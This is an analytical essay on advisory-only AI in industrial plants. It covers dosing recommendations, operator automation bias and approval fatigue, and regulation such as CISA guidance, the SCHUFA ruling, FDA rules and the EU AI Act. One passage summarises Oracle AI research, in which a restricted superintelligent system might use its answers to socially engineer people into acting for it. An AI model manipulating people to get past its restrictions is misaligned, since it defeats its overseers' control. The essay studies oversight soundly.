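# When Plant Operators Routinely Accept AI Recommendations: Is Advisory-Only AI Still Only Advice?

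## How AI advice reaches the process in a plant

An advisory-only AI system in an industrial plant recommends changes to the process but cannot make them. It may propose a higher chemical dose at a waterworks or a lower temperature at a refinery, and an operator in the control room decides whether to make the change. These plants count the operator's decision as a safeguard, since a wrong recommendation does no harm until somebody acts on it. At some plants, though, operators act on almost all the advice they receive. How well the safeguard works there depends on what operators do between receiving a recommendation and acting on it.

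### The control room

An operator monitors the process from the control room and changes its settings. Operators in a large plant seldom turn valves by hand, as control loops make most of those adjustments. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes the parts of a loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, applies the correction. The cycle then repeats, at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. A household thermostat works the same way. Someone who turns the dial from 19 to 21 degrees changes only the setpoint, and the thermostat then runs the boiler for as long as it takes to reach 21.

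A distributed control system connects many such loops. The controllers sit near the equipment they regulate, and a network links them to screens in the control room, where the operator reads measurements, responds to alarms and types new setpoints. The network carries those setpoints to the controllers. The output of one loop can serve as the setpoint of another. Many refineries and chemical plants also use advanced process control, in which software adjusts many variables at once to keep a unit close to its best operating point. These plants therefore already have software that changes the process by itself.

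The operator's remaining job is supervision, which is hardest when something goes wrong. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) covers a talk by Colin Hams of the automation supplier Honeywell. Hams said that operators can oversee hundreds of variables in steady conditions but can actively follow only three to five during a start-up or an upset, when manual interventions may rise from a few an hour to hundreds. These figures come from a supplier's product presentation, but they do explain why suppliers aim much of their AI at start-ups and upsets.

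### One recommendation, from sensor to pump

To clean river water, treatment plants add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that a filter can catch them. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, and too much wastes money. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023), a study of prediction methods at a working drinking-water plant, reports that too much can also degrade the filter over the long run. The right dose changes with the river water, which is clear under winter ice and muddy during the spring thaw.

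Operators can find the dose without AI. In a jar test, they treat samples of the raw water with different doses and compare the results. The purpose is to find the chemicals and dose that give the best filtering and settling (Schott, 2022, *Jar Testing Procedures and Materials*). Guidance from the State of Oregon also lists streaming current monitoring, which tracks an instrument reading related to the electrical charge on the particles, and warns that relying only on past practice may not be enough.

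Suppose a plant treats 100 litres of water a second with 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre, and heavy rain muddies the river. The figures are invented, but the path from AI advice to the process is typical.

1. Sensors report the water's cloudiness (turbidity), its temperature and acidity, the flow, and the pressure on the filter. The plant that Janjua and colleagues studied produces 480 such values every second. Some of them are wrong at any given time, because sensors get dirty and operators have to clean them by hand.
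2. A model that has learned from years of these records estimates how the water will respond to different doses. Such estimates can be good enough to be worth money. In *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing* (2025), a model-based dosing system at a drinking-water plant cut average coagulant use by 28 per cent.
3. The software proposes a dose of 36 milligrams per litre.
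4. The operator reads the proposal. A careful reading might include the turbidity trend, a look at the river, a question about when somebody last cleaned the sensor, or a jar test. A quick one might go no further than noticing that 36 looks reasonable for a wet day.
5. The operator types 36 into the setpoint field.
6. The controller multiplies dose by flow and gets 3.6 grams of coagulant a second. If the stock solution holds 600 grams per litre, the pump must now deliver 6 millilitres a second where it delivered 5 before. The controller would carry out a wrong setpoint just as faithfully.
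7. The water responds, and the sensors send new readings to the model. The next recommendation starts from a plant that the last one has already changed.

The fourth step could be a safeguard, but it is harder than it looks. Oregon's guidance says that a plant should never shut off its primary coagulant, so an operator can reject a recommended dose of zero at a glance. But a recommended dose of 36 looks ordinary even when 31 would have been enough. A model's fit with the plant's own history can't show whether a dose is right, because that history reflects past practice, and Oregon advises plants not to rely exclusively on past practice. A jar test provides evidence independent of the model, but it takes time.

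Feedback may also come too late to teach the operator much. Janjua and colleagues note that a change in coagulant shows in the filter pressure within about 30 minutes, whereas damage from overdosing may take months to appear. *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, a Wastewater Digest article by two engineers at Jacobs, describes a plant in Wilmington, Delaware, where a model recommends disinfectant doses. Operators there receive eight notifications a day, timed to their rounds. Laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days, so between eight and 24 more recommendations arrive before the result for the first one.

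### Where write access removes the person

Only the fourth and fifth steps need a human being. Write access, the technical ability of software to change a setpoint, an output or control logic, would remove both, and the number 36 would go straight from the model to the controller. The rule that forbids this, so that software may recommend a change but only a person may make it, is the advisory-only boundary. Engineers also speak of open loop, where a person carries out the software's recommendation, and closed loop, where the software carries it out. (NIST uses "open loop" more narrowly, for a system that runs on established settings.)

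Some water plants already let AI software change process settings without an operator approving each change. The Canadian company RLCore sells software that adjusts chemical dosing, pumps and blowers on top of a plant's existing controls, while the operator can take over at any time. Its co-founder Martha White, who also co-wrote the study by Janjua and colleagues, explained why in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*: "People can't sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes." That would be 288 changes a day, whereas staff at the plant in the 2023 study typically changed the dose no more than once a day. Giving software write access therefore changes how often decisions are made as well as who makes them, and at the faster pace operators can't practically approve each one.

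RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes software that sets the coagulant dose at a plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, within limits that the operators manage. The company claims 13 per cent lower chemical costs and a response time of one hour, down from twelve. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* gives the same 13 per cent as a reduction in chemical use. The operators no longer judge each dose, but they still choose the limits and step in when they have information that the software lacks. RL Core's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, gave the example of a football game that will raise the load on the plant.

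### Three kinds of advice

Different kinds of AI advice leave the operator with different amounts of work. An explanation or alarm summary describes the state of the plant, for example that filter pressure has risen since six o'clock, following a rise in turbidity. The operator must still find the cause and choose a response. A diagnosis names a cause, such as a fouled turbidity sensor, but the operator must still choose the response. A specific setpoint is a number to enter, so the operator only has to accept or reject it. An operator who accepts every alarm summary may therefore still make all the decisions, while one who enters every recommended setpoint has reproduced the software's decisions exactly.

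Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant belongs mostly at the explanatory end. This AI copilot explains plant conditions and recommends actions. It went on general release in spring 2026 (Automation World, *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*, 2026). The oil company TotalEnergies began piloting it in October 2024 on the delayed coker at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. A delayed coker heats heavy residual oil until it cracks into lighter products.

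Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on a talk by Thomas Klein, who works on process control at the site. One use of the assistant is to forecast dips in steam pressure. A dip can trip a compressor, which may shut down the plant and send gas to the flare, and operators have little time to decide which less important equipment to cut off from steam. The assistant predicted dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before. Honeywell (2025) had previously reported five events forecast an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. Klein said that operators had acted on at least two alerts. This is a small number reported by the customer, and neither account gives the number of false alerts. The operator still has to choose how to respond to each alert.

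Two other models at Port Arthur each reached about 75 per cent accuracy. One detects coke build-up in heater tubes and advises when to clean them, and Klein thought it promising. The other predicted when the coke drums would need switching, but TotalEnergies dropped it because switching also depends on conditions the model did not include.

Since January 2026 the pilot has included alarm guidance for more than 300 coker tags (a tag is a named point in the control system, such as one sensor). For each alarm, the guidance shows what happened in the past and which response worked best. This is closer to an instruction, though neither Klein nor Honeywell describes any numerical setpoint advice. TotalEnergies' experts approved the guidance beforehand, and Honeywell promises in its brochure *Experion Operations Assistant* that only approved advice reaches the operator. This approval adds a second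 human check, by people with time to think. But they cannot know in advance what state the coker will be in when an alarm sounds, so the operator still needs to check that the response suits current conditions.

That later check can be very brief. As presented in 2024, Honeywell's assistant let operators choose among likely actions and start one "with a single click", according to Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024).

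AVA, an adviser from the software company AspenTech, comes closer to recommending specific settings. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* describes a demonstration in which a user asks about a crude-oil unit running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA takes a snapshot of the controller's state, simulates changes to one variable after another, and ranks the results by how close they come to the target, so an operator can at least compare several options. Dow has tested AVA on a couple of applications with mixed results and has not yet given it to its operators.

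Honeywell's next product goes beyond advice. Honeywell (2026) announced Experion Cognition as a platform for "recommendations and automated decisions", with a proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi and sales planned for the third quarter of 2026. In the version that Hams previewed, the software can replace a drifting sensor's value with a calculated one on its own. The controller then moves the valve based on the calculated value, even though no setpoint has changed.

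### Automation bias, complacency and approval fatigue

Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, worries that an operator may carry out a recommendation without understanding what caused the condition it addresses. Either a restricted heat exchanger or a plugging instrument can explain why a unit is underperforming, and making a change without investigating has different consequences in each case. Three terms describe how people come to skip the investigation, and they overlap and are easy to confuse.

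Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it leaves out, despite available contrary information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong direction. For example, an operator enters the recommended dose of 36 although a jar test points to 31. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, the river turns brown, no recommendation arrives, and the operator leaves the dose at 30. A plant that counts only its responses to recommendations will miss errors of omission, because they occur when there is no recommendation.

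Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues treat falling vigilance as part of automation bias, but the two are worth separating because they are detected differently. Automation bias shows in a decision that went against the evidence, while complacency can go on for months without a bad decision if the advice happens to be right, so finding it requires watching what the operator looks at. Because the right amount of checking depends on the model's reliability and the consequences of an error, an operator who rarely checks a model that is almost never wrong, on a dose where errors do little harm, may be using their time well.

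Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests for approval. It is caused by repetition and can occur even when the person doesn't trust the system. An operator at a plant like Wilmington's could seriously doubt the model and still give the eighth notification of the day less thought than the first.

All three can be logged as "accepted", and so can an operator's careful agreement with good advice. If operators carry out nearly every recommendation, what does the human step add?

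## The case that an operator's decision is a real safeguard

Those who see the operator's decision as a safeguard would say it adds a check by someone who knows things about the plant that the model doesn't take into account. They would add that a high acceptance rate (the share of all recommendations that operators carry out) isn't evidence against the check. At a wastewater plant in Pima County, Arizona, operators follow a model's recommended chlorine doses nearly 100 per cent of the time. The two Jacobs engineers writing in Wastewater Digest attribute this to the advice itself, which draws on the plant's own history. They report that the plant cut its disinfectant feed rates by 49 per cent while staying within its permit. If the advice is that good, an operator who rejected a fifth of it would be doing the job badly. But the engineers don't report how many wrong recommendations operators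 rejected, so the figures don't show whether operators were checking the advice.

### Why suppliers leave the decision with operators

"Taking control away from operators introduces unnecessary risk," writes Todd Walden, a technical specialist at Emerson, which supplies control systems to power and water plants, in *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026). Emerson reasons that conventional control logic is deterministic, meaning that the same readings always produce the same action, so engineers can work out beforehand what it will do, while an AI adviser adapts to its context and is harder to predict. As described in *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?*, the company therefore places the AI in a layer beside the control system, where it can suggest causes and corrective actions but can't operate a control loop. On its product page, *Ovation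 Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*, Emerson adds that users "remain responsible for reviewing and validating AI outputs".

Honeywell puts more weight on the time an operator has to act. When Honeywell (2026) launched its operations assistant, it said that during the pilots, including Chevron's, the assistant made its predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have occurred. In ten minutes an operator can call a colleague in the field or look at a second instrument. Honeywell calls the arrangement "human-autonomy teaming", as Control Global reported in 2024.

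Operators were checking software's proposals long before vendors offered AI copilots. According to *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, plants seldom connect suppliers' control and optimisation packages to fully automatic control, and control-room operators check the results and implement them. That is too sweeping for the many refineries where advanced process control adjusts the plant by itself, but it makes it seem less likely that AI marketing invented the advisory-only boundary.

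However, these companies sell the AI in question, and none of them reports how many errors operators have caught. Making users responsible for checking the output also benefits a supplier whose product may be wrong. The suppliers don't treat the human decision as permanent, either. Emerson calls fully autonomous operation a longer-term goal. SME Channels' *Honeywell unveils AI-powered Experion Cognition* reports that Honeywell promotes the product's automated decisions partly as a way to widen each operator's responsibilities. The suppliers' case is best read as a claim about the AI they sell today, which they don't yet consider predictable enough to run a plant unsupervised.

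### The December 2025 guidance

Government agencies have made a more careful version of the case in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published the document with seven other agencies, including the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It creates no legal duties, and the agencies describe every action under it as voluntary. It makes many recommendations and a few unqualified statements.

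CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners write in their guidance, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." By safety they mean physical safety around systems that can harm people or property. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, that is, produce a plausible but false answer. This is the guidance's strongest language about what AI should not do, though it is not quite absolute. The agencies note that a false answer would also give operators incorrect information for their own decisions, so they don't regard a language model as harmless just because a person makes the final decision.

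The agencies recommend keeping a person in the decision but do not require it. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI systems may respond too slowly. They do not rule out such control, and they also discuss AI that updates control logic itself. There they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state as points at which a person can step in, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency's summary of the guidance, encourages owners to involve a human in "critical decisions" but leaves plants to work out which decisions are critical.

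For AI that only recommends, the agencies suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process, in which staff review and record a proposed change before making it. This involves much more than one click on a screen, and it is hard to imagine a plant doing it for eight disinfectant doses a day.

The agencies expect human decision-making to add operators' knowledge of context, help detect and correct the AI's errors, and keep people trained for an emergency. The guidance cites no study for any of these benefits. In the same guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC raise the main concern on the other side, that staff may rely too much on automation, miss safety-critical information that the AI has missed, and lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed.

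The agencies' remedy is to train staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is invalid. They also say owners should know how often the system raises false alarms, how often it misses real problems, and the ratio of false alarms to true ones. Relying on operators with this training and information makes the agencies' position stronger than the suppliers', but also much more demanding.

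### The argument in premises

Put together, the case runs like this:

1. The operator has information that the model lacks, such as reports from the field, smells and sounds, and maintenance under way.
2. The operator can refuse a recommendation without giving a reason.
3. The operator answers for the result.
4. If most of the advice is good, a competent operator will accept most of it.

When operators accept nearly all of an AI's recommendations, the AI may be giving good advice and the operators may be checking it competently. A senior accountant who signs off nearly all of a careful junior's entries isn't negligent if she would have stopped the bad ones.

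Operators may also have used their judgement before any recommendation arrives. Wastewater Digest reports that operators at the Woodland Davis Clean Water Agency in California asked for and got a choice between two approaches to optimisation, one based on a target turbidity and the other on how much water a filter handles in a run. An operator who chooses the approach and then accepts every recommendation has still made an important decision that the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

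The claim about separate knowledge has the best support. Bertelsen and Nielsen (1999), in *Dynamics in Wastewater Treatment*, followed workers at a Danish plant with hand-held video cameras on six days over five months. The plant already had automatic optimisation of nitrogen removal, yet the workers still watched for physical signs of trouble. One of them looked at and listened to a particular gas motor on his daily round. Control Global's *Sometimes operators sense changes missed by managers and engineers* (2018) gives similar examples, including a bearing with a new squeal and a valve in an unfamiliar position. It also describes a chemical plant where about one in ten shipments came out the wrong colour and laboratory samples didn't explain why. After a conversation with the operations team, the plant's instrument specialist went to the storage tanks, where his sensors showed that a vent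 sometimes stuck open and let in air.

Neither account involves AI advice, and the second is a columnist's anecdote, but they show that people who work in a plant notice things its instruments miss. The Danish plant had eight employees, and the people who walked the site knew its machines well. But in a large refinery, the person at the screen may never hear the bearing and depends on somebody outside to mention it.

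A water-treatment model shows how much an AI system's inputs can leave out. *Implementation of an environmental decision support system for controlling the pre-oxidation step* (Godo-Pla, Emiliano and colleagues, 2020) describes software built for a drinking-water plant that serves the Barcelona area. The software recommends a dose of permanganate, a chemical that oxidises metals and organic matter at the start of treatment. Its model uses four measurements of the raw water: temperature, turbidity, absorption of ultraviolet light, and flow. If a technician took the turbidity probe out for cleaning and the reading dropped to nearly zero, the model would calculate a dose as if the river were clear. An operator who knew about the cleaning would have good grounds to reject that dose at once. The case for the operator's decision as a safeguard is strongest in situations like this, where what the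 operator knows bears directly on the model's error.

Beside each recommendation, the Barcelona software also displays the model's uncertainty and the range of doses that staff chose in the past under similar conditions (water within 2.5 degrees of the present temperature, for instance). Operators can therefore see when a recommended dose falls outside that range. Overdoses are also easy to spot because too much permanganate turns the water pink, but the colour appears only after the dose has gone in, and an underdose produces no such warning.

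Godo-Pla and colleagues tested their model against the doses the plant had actually used, which averaged 0.82 milligrams per litre, and it came within about 0.13 milligrams per litre. A model that learns from past doses will tend to recommend what experienced staff would have chosen themselves. That gives them a good reason to agree with it, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that the dose is right.

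The freedom to refuse without giving a reason matters because a suspicion is often hard to put into words. An operator who thinks the water smells wrong may be right well before the laboratory can say why, and having to write a justification might make him drop the objection. Operators may still feel pressure to accept the advice. The systems described in Wastewater Digest track how often operators adopt it, and the engineers treat a rising figure as a sign of growing trust. If managers begin to treat that figure as a target, operators will have a reason to accept the advice that is unrelated to whether the dose is right.

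Being accountable for the result gives the operator a reason to check a recommendation carefully, but it can also discourage overruling it. An operator who overrules the software and is wrong has to explain the decision alone, while one who followed it can cite the recommendation. The agencies say that humans are responsible, which includes more people than the operators. They add that humans make the tools that ensure oversight and safety, and elsewhere they call for clear roles for data owners, model developers and users, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. On that view, the engineer who chose the model is also accountable for it.

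### Rejecting the right recommendations

All four premises could be true of an operator who never stops an error. The argument needs a fifth premise, that the operator rejects wrong advice more often than sound advice.

If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an operator who investigates and refuses exactly those 20 has the same 98 per cent acceptance rate as one who refuses every fiftieth recommendation without reading it. The first operator stops every error, while the second stops fewer than one on average and rejects about 20 good recommendations. Telling them apart requires the wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong recommendations that operators carry out. The premise that operators refuse wrong advice more often than sound advice is also only a minimum. An operator who refused 3 per cent of wrong advice and 2 per cent of sound advice would satisfy it but give the plant almost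 no protection.

An operator's separate knowledge helps only when it concerns the particular error in the recommendation. Hearing a bearing squeal tells him about the bearing, but not whether the river water needs 36 milligrams of coagulant per litre or 31. He also needs to have the relevant knowledge, or time to get it, before he answers. The value of a refusal also depends on what happens next. If he simply refused the 36, the dose would stay at 30, which is slightly too low, and he would still have to find the better number himself.

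This is why a formal right to refuse isn't enough to make an operator's decision a safeguard. Operators need that right, because their knowledge is no use if they have to follow the software regardless. But when Emerson makes users responsible for validating the output, or the Jacobs engineers write that the operator always retains the authority to decline, they describe what operators may do and who is accountable. Whether operators' decisions protect the plant depends on what they do when the advice is wrong.

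## The case that routinely accepted advice is control

The opposing case is that an operator who accepts every recommendation acts as an actuator, the part of a control loop, such as a valve, that applies whatever correction the controller calculates. For example, dosing software might calculate a dose from the plant's sensor readings of the river, and the operator might set the pump to whatever number appears. Engineers call this open loop, but the water gets the same doses as it would if the software had write access.

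If so, the software ought to meet the standards a plant would set for a controller. Before engineers let software move a valve, they would want to know how it behaves when a sensor fails, how far and how fast it can change a setpoint, and what it does when data stop arriving. Those questions are easier to skip for advisory software, because a person is there to catch its mistakes. Emerson keeps its AI out of the control loops because it considers AI harder to predict than conventional logic. But if operators carry out everything the AI recommends, that less predictable output still reaches the process after a short delay.

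The operator's right to refuse isn't enough to make software advisory. At Drayton Valley, software sets the coagulant dose by itself, and nobody would call it advisory even though the operators can take over at any time. One difference is that software with write access changes the dose even if the operator does nothing, whereas a recommendation has no effect until someone enters it. That could matter a great deal on a day when the operator is busy or suspicious, but it matters less at a plant where he reliably enters the number at every round.

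### If the advice had been different

The weak step in this argument is inferring that the software controls the operator's action because the action is predictable. Staff at the Barcelona plant would probably agree with most of their model's recommendations, because the model comes close to the doses the plant used in the past. Anyone could then predict the staff's doses from the screen, even if the staff never looked at it.

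A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Suppose an operator would choose a dose *u* unaided, the software recommends *r*, and he enters

*a = u + k(r − u)*

where *k* is the pull of the advice. If *k* is 0 he ignores the software, and if *k* is 1 he enters whatever it recommends. When the software recommends what he would have chosen anyway, *r* equals *u*, and he enters the same dose whatever the value of *k*. An operator who ignores the screen and one who copies from it then leave identical records, and the log shows both as accepting.

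The two operators act differently only when the advice changes for a reason unrelated to the water. Suppose both would otherwise enter 36 milligrams of coagulant per litre, but a dirty turbidity sensor raises the recommendation to 44. The operator who ignores the software still enters 36, while the one who copies it enters 44. Whether the software controls the dose therefore depends on what the operator would have done if the advice had been different and the river the same. A log of accepted recommendations can't show this, so the plant would have to vary the advice or record the operator's own choice before he sees the software's recommendation.

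Advice controls the plant if different advice would have led to a different result, even if the operator would have done the same thing with no advice at all. A thermostat works the same way. On some days the householder would have run the boiler by hand for exactly as long as the thermostat did. The thermostat made no difference to the temperature on those days, but it was still controlling the boiler, because a different reading would have changed the result. Similarly, an operator who copies every number is an actuator even in months when he would have picked the same numbers himself, though this may go unnoticed until the model goes wrong.

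Real operators don't have a single fixed *k*. Someone who would enter 44 without much thought would still refuse a dose of zero. He acts as an actuator within the range of believable doses and as a safeguard outside it. This claim is more modest than "accepted advice is control" and seems to describe most operators better. The width of that range matters a lot. He protects the plant well if every dose that could do harm looks absurd, even though he follows all other recommendations, but not if a believable dose like 44 can do harm.

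A high *k* isn't a sign of carelessness either. An operator who knows that the model is usually better than he is should change the dose when its recommendation changes, because a new recommendation is evidence that the water has changed. But he will also change the dose when only the sensor has changed. With a high *k*, the quality of the dose depends mainly on the model and its sensors, so the plant should look for errors there.

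An operator who routinely accepts recommendations may still control other things. Operators at the Woodland Davis agency, for example, chose what the optimisation should aim for. If they then accepted every recommendation, the software would be roughly like a thermostat whose dial they had set.

### Earlier forms of the argument

Philosophers were treating advice as a way of acting on the world well before suppliers sold AI copilots. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined "Oracle AI", an AI that does nothing except answer questions. The paper considered a superintelligent system, far more capable than people, whose goals might be flawed. It found considerable challenges even in the narrow approach of restricting such a system to answers so that it can't pursue those goals. The summary in LessWrong's *Oracle AI* lists social engineering among these challenges,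 meaning that the system might use its answers to get people to do what it can't do itself.

Most of that danger doesn't apply to a dosing model, which isn't trying to persuade anybody. But its answers still affect the world as soon as somebody acts on them, however well engineers have isolated the software. In a plant, a dirty sensor and a busy operator can lead to a wrong dose without any manipulation. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered which questions are safe to ask an oracle, and plants face a similar choice. An operator who asks why the filter pressure is rising still has to decide what to do about it, while one who asks for a dose only has to enter or refuse a number.

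Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines policies that let governments use algorithms as long as a person has some oversight of the final decision or control over it. Many of these policies treat human oversight as what makes the algorithm acceptable, although nobody had thoroughly examined whether such oversight works. Green argues that if people can't oversee algorithms as the policies intend, the policies have the perverse effect of shielding algorithms from scrutiny without addressing the original concerns.

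A plant could make the same mistake. Engineers who would require limits and failure tests for a controller may ask for less when an operator makes the final decision. If the operator then accepts every recommendation, the plant has neither those safeguards nor an independent human check. Green's criticism applies quite directly to the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, which cites no study to support the benefits it attributes to human decision-making.

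Still, plants are in a better position than the agencies Green wrote about to check whether people catch errors. A laboratory can usually establish within days whether the disinfectant dose was high enough, whereas people can dispute for years whether a public authority decided a case correctly.

Those who argue that the operator still makes the decision also rely on his being answerable for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to be careful with that premise. When an automated system is involved in an accident, a person who had only limited control over it can take the blame, which protects the technology. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

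Her cases include the pilots of an Air France airliner, the safety driver of an Uber car and the control-room operators at Three Mile Island, according to an Observer column on the blog Memex. Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear station where a reactor partly melted in 1979, is the closest of these to an industrial plant with an AI adviser. A relief valve had stuck open, but an indicator in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators made serious errors, but they had misleading information on their panels.

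Emerson, for example, makes users responsible for checking the AI's output. That is reasonable when an operator has an hour to run a jar test. But at a plant like Wilmington's, new recommendations keep arriving long before the laboratory result for the first. If an operator there had no practical way to tell a bad dose from a good one, making him responsible for checking it mostly protects the supplier. Elish's concept doesn't show which of these situations a given plant is in, because that depends on what the operator could and would have done if the advice had been wrong.

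### Credit scores and medical software

Courts and regulators in other fields have dealt with influential advice, and they have tended not to treat it as only advice just because a person is present. The rules on credit scores and medical software don't apply to industrial process advice, so they are only analogies for plants. The EU AI Act can apply directly to industrial process advice.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely a person is to meet payment commitments and passes the score to a bank, which decides whether to lend. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing. The Court had to decide whether calculating a score could itself be such a decision, even though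 the bank made the final decision on the loan.

The Court held that the score could itself count as a decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and that treating the score only as preparation for the bank's decision would risk circumventing the rule and leaving a gap in people's protection. The Court didn't settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to the law firm Michalsons, it sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows the scoring.

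A similar gap could open at a plant, where the supplier can say that the operator validates the output and the operator can say that he followed the recommendation. The SCHUFA judgment closes the gap by making the producer of the score answerable for a decision. But refusal "in almost all cases" doesn't quite prove control under the counterfactual test, since banks might have refused the same applicants after their own checks. "Draws strongly" comes closer, because a bank that draws strongly on a score would presumably decide differently if the score changed.

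The GDPR rule doesn't cover a recommended coagulant dose, however closely an operator follows it, because the dose isn't a decision about a person based on that person's data. The rule may also change. The law firm DLA Piper reported in mid-2026 that a separate proposal to amend the EU's data and privacy laws was still in the legislative process.

The test used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is perhaps the most useful for plants, although it concerns software that advises doctors. Congress decided in 2016 that some of this software isn't a medical device, which frees it from the FDA's device rules. The FDA explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current version dates from 29 January. The fourth condition, according to the statute as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software lets the professional "independently review the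 basis" for a recommendation, so that he or she isn't meant to "rely primarily" on it. Software that fails this condition is a medical device, which the FDA can regulate. The human-as-actuator argument leads to a similar rule, that software should meet the standards for software that acts if a person can't properly check its advice.

The 2026 guidance makes that fourth condition more important. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, but Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if it is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is the medical equivalent of a setpoint. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition because the doctor may have no chance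 to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. It will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

The test gives different answers for different kinds of plant advice. An operator with time to study the uncertainty and past doses that the Barcelona software displays could probably pass as an independent reviewer. It is doubtful whether an operator with 10 minutes to decide which equipment to cut off from steam could. During a start-up with hundreds of interventions an hour, independent review of each recommendation is hardly possible. A serious limit of the test is that it concerns whether the software allows a review, so an operator who has the time and information but accepts the advice without reviewing it would still satisfy it.

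### Where the EU AI Act reaches plants

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants aren't on that list, but their AI may still be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system at a waterworks is high-risk only if a government has also designated the company using it a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same dosing software could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another.

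These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports, and it produced this timetable:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed uses, including water, gas, heating and electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
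| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also removes machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A system in service before the requirements apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So an AI adviser installed at a private water company next year could run for a long time without meeting any of the high-risk requirements.

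Every organisation in the EU that uses AI at work must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, roughly their ability to make informed use of the system. Since the Omnibus, the Act has specified that organisations do not have to guarantee a particular level of literacy in any individual.

Two of the Act's provisions, Article 14 and Article 6(3), deal with advice itself, and the Omnibus changed neither. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes being able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. The legislators evidently didn't assume that a system is safe because it only advises. But people can be aware of a bias and still act on it, and Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong recommendations they may carry out.

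Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed uses from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. A system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task may qualify. The phrase "materially influencing" fits the argument about routine acceptance well, since advice that an operator always follows plainly influences the outcome.

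The European Commission interprets the article in its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft to mean that human involvement can't by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category, though it may support a claim that the system's role is only preparatory. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, written mainly for employers, adds that how people make decisions in practice still matters, particularly where they systematically rely on AI output.

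Article 6(3) will seldom matter to a plant. As McCann FitzGerald explain, infrastructure software is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure, and software that does so has more than a narrow or preparatory role. The question for a plant is therefore whether its AI adviser is a safety component.

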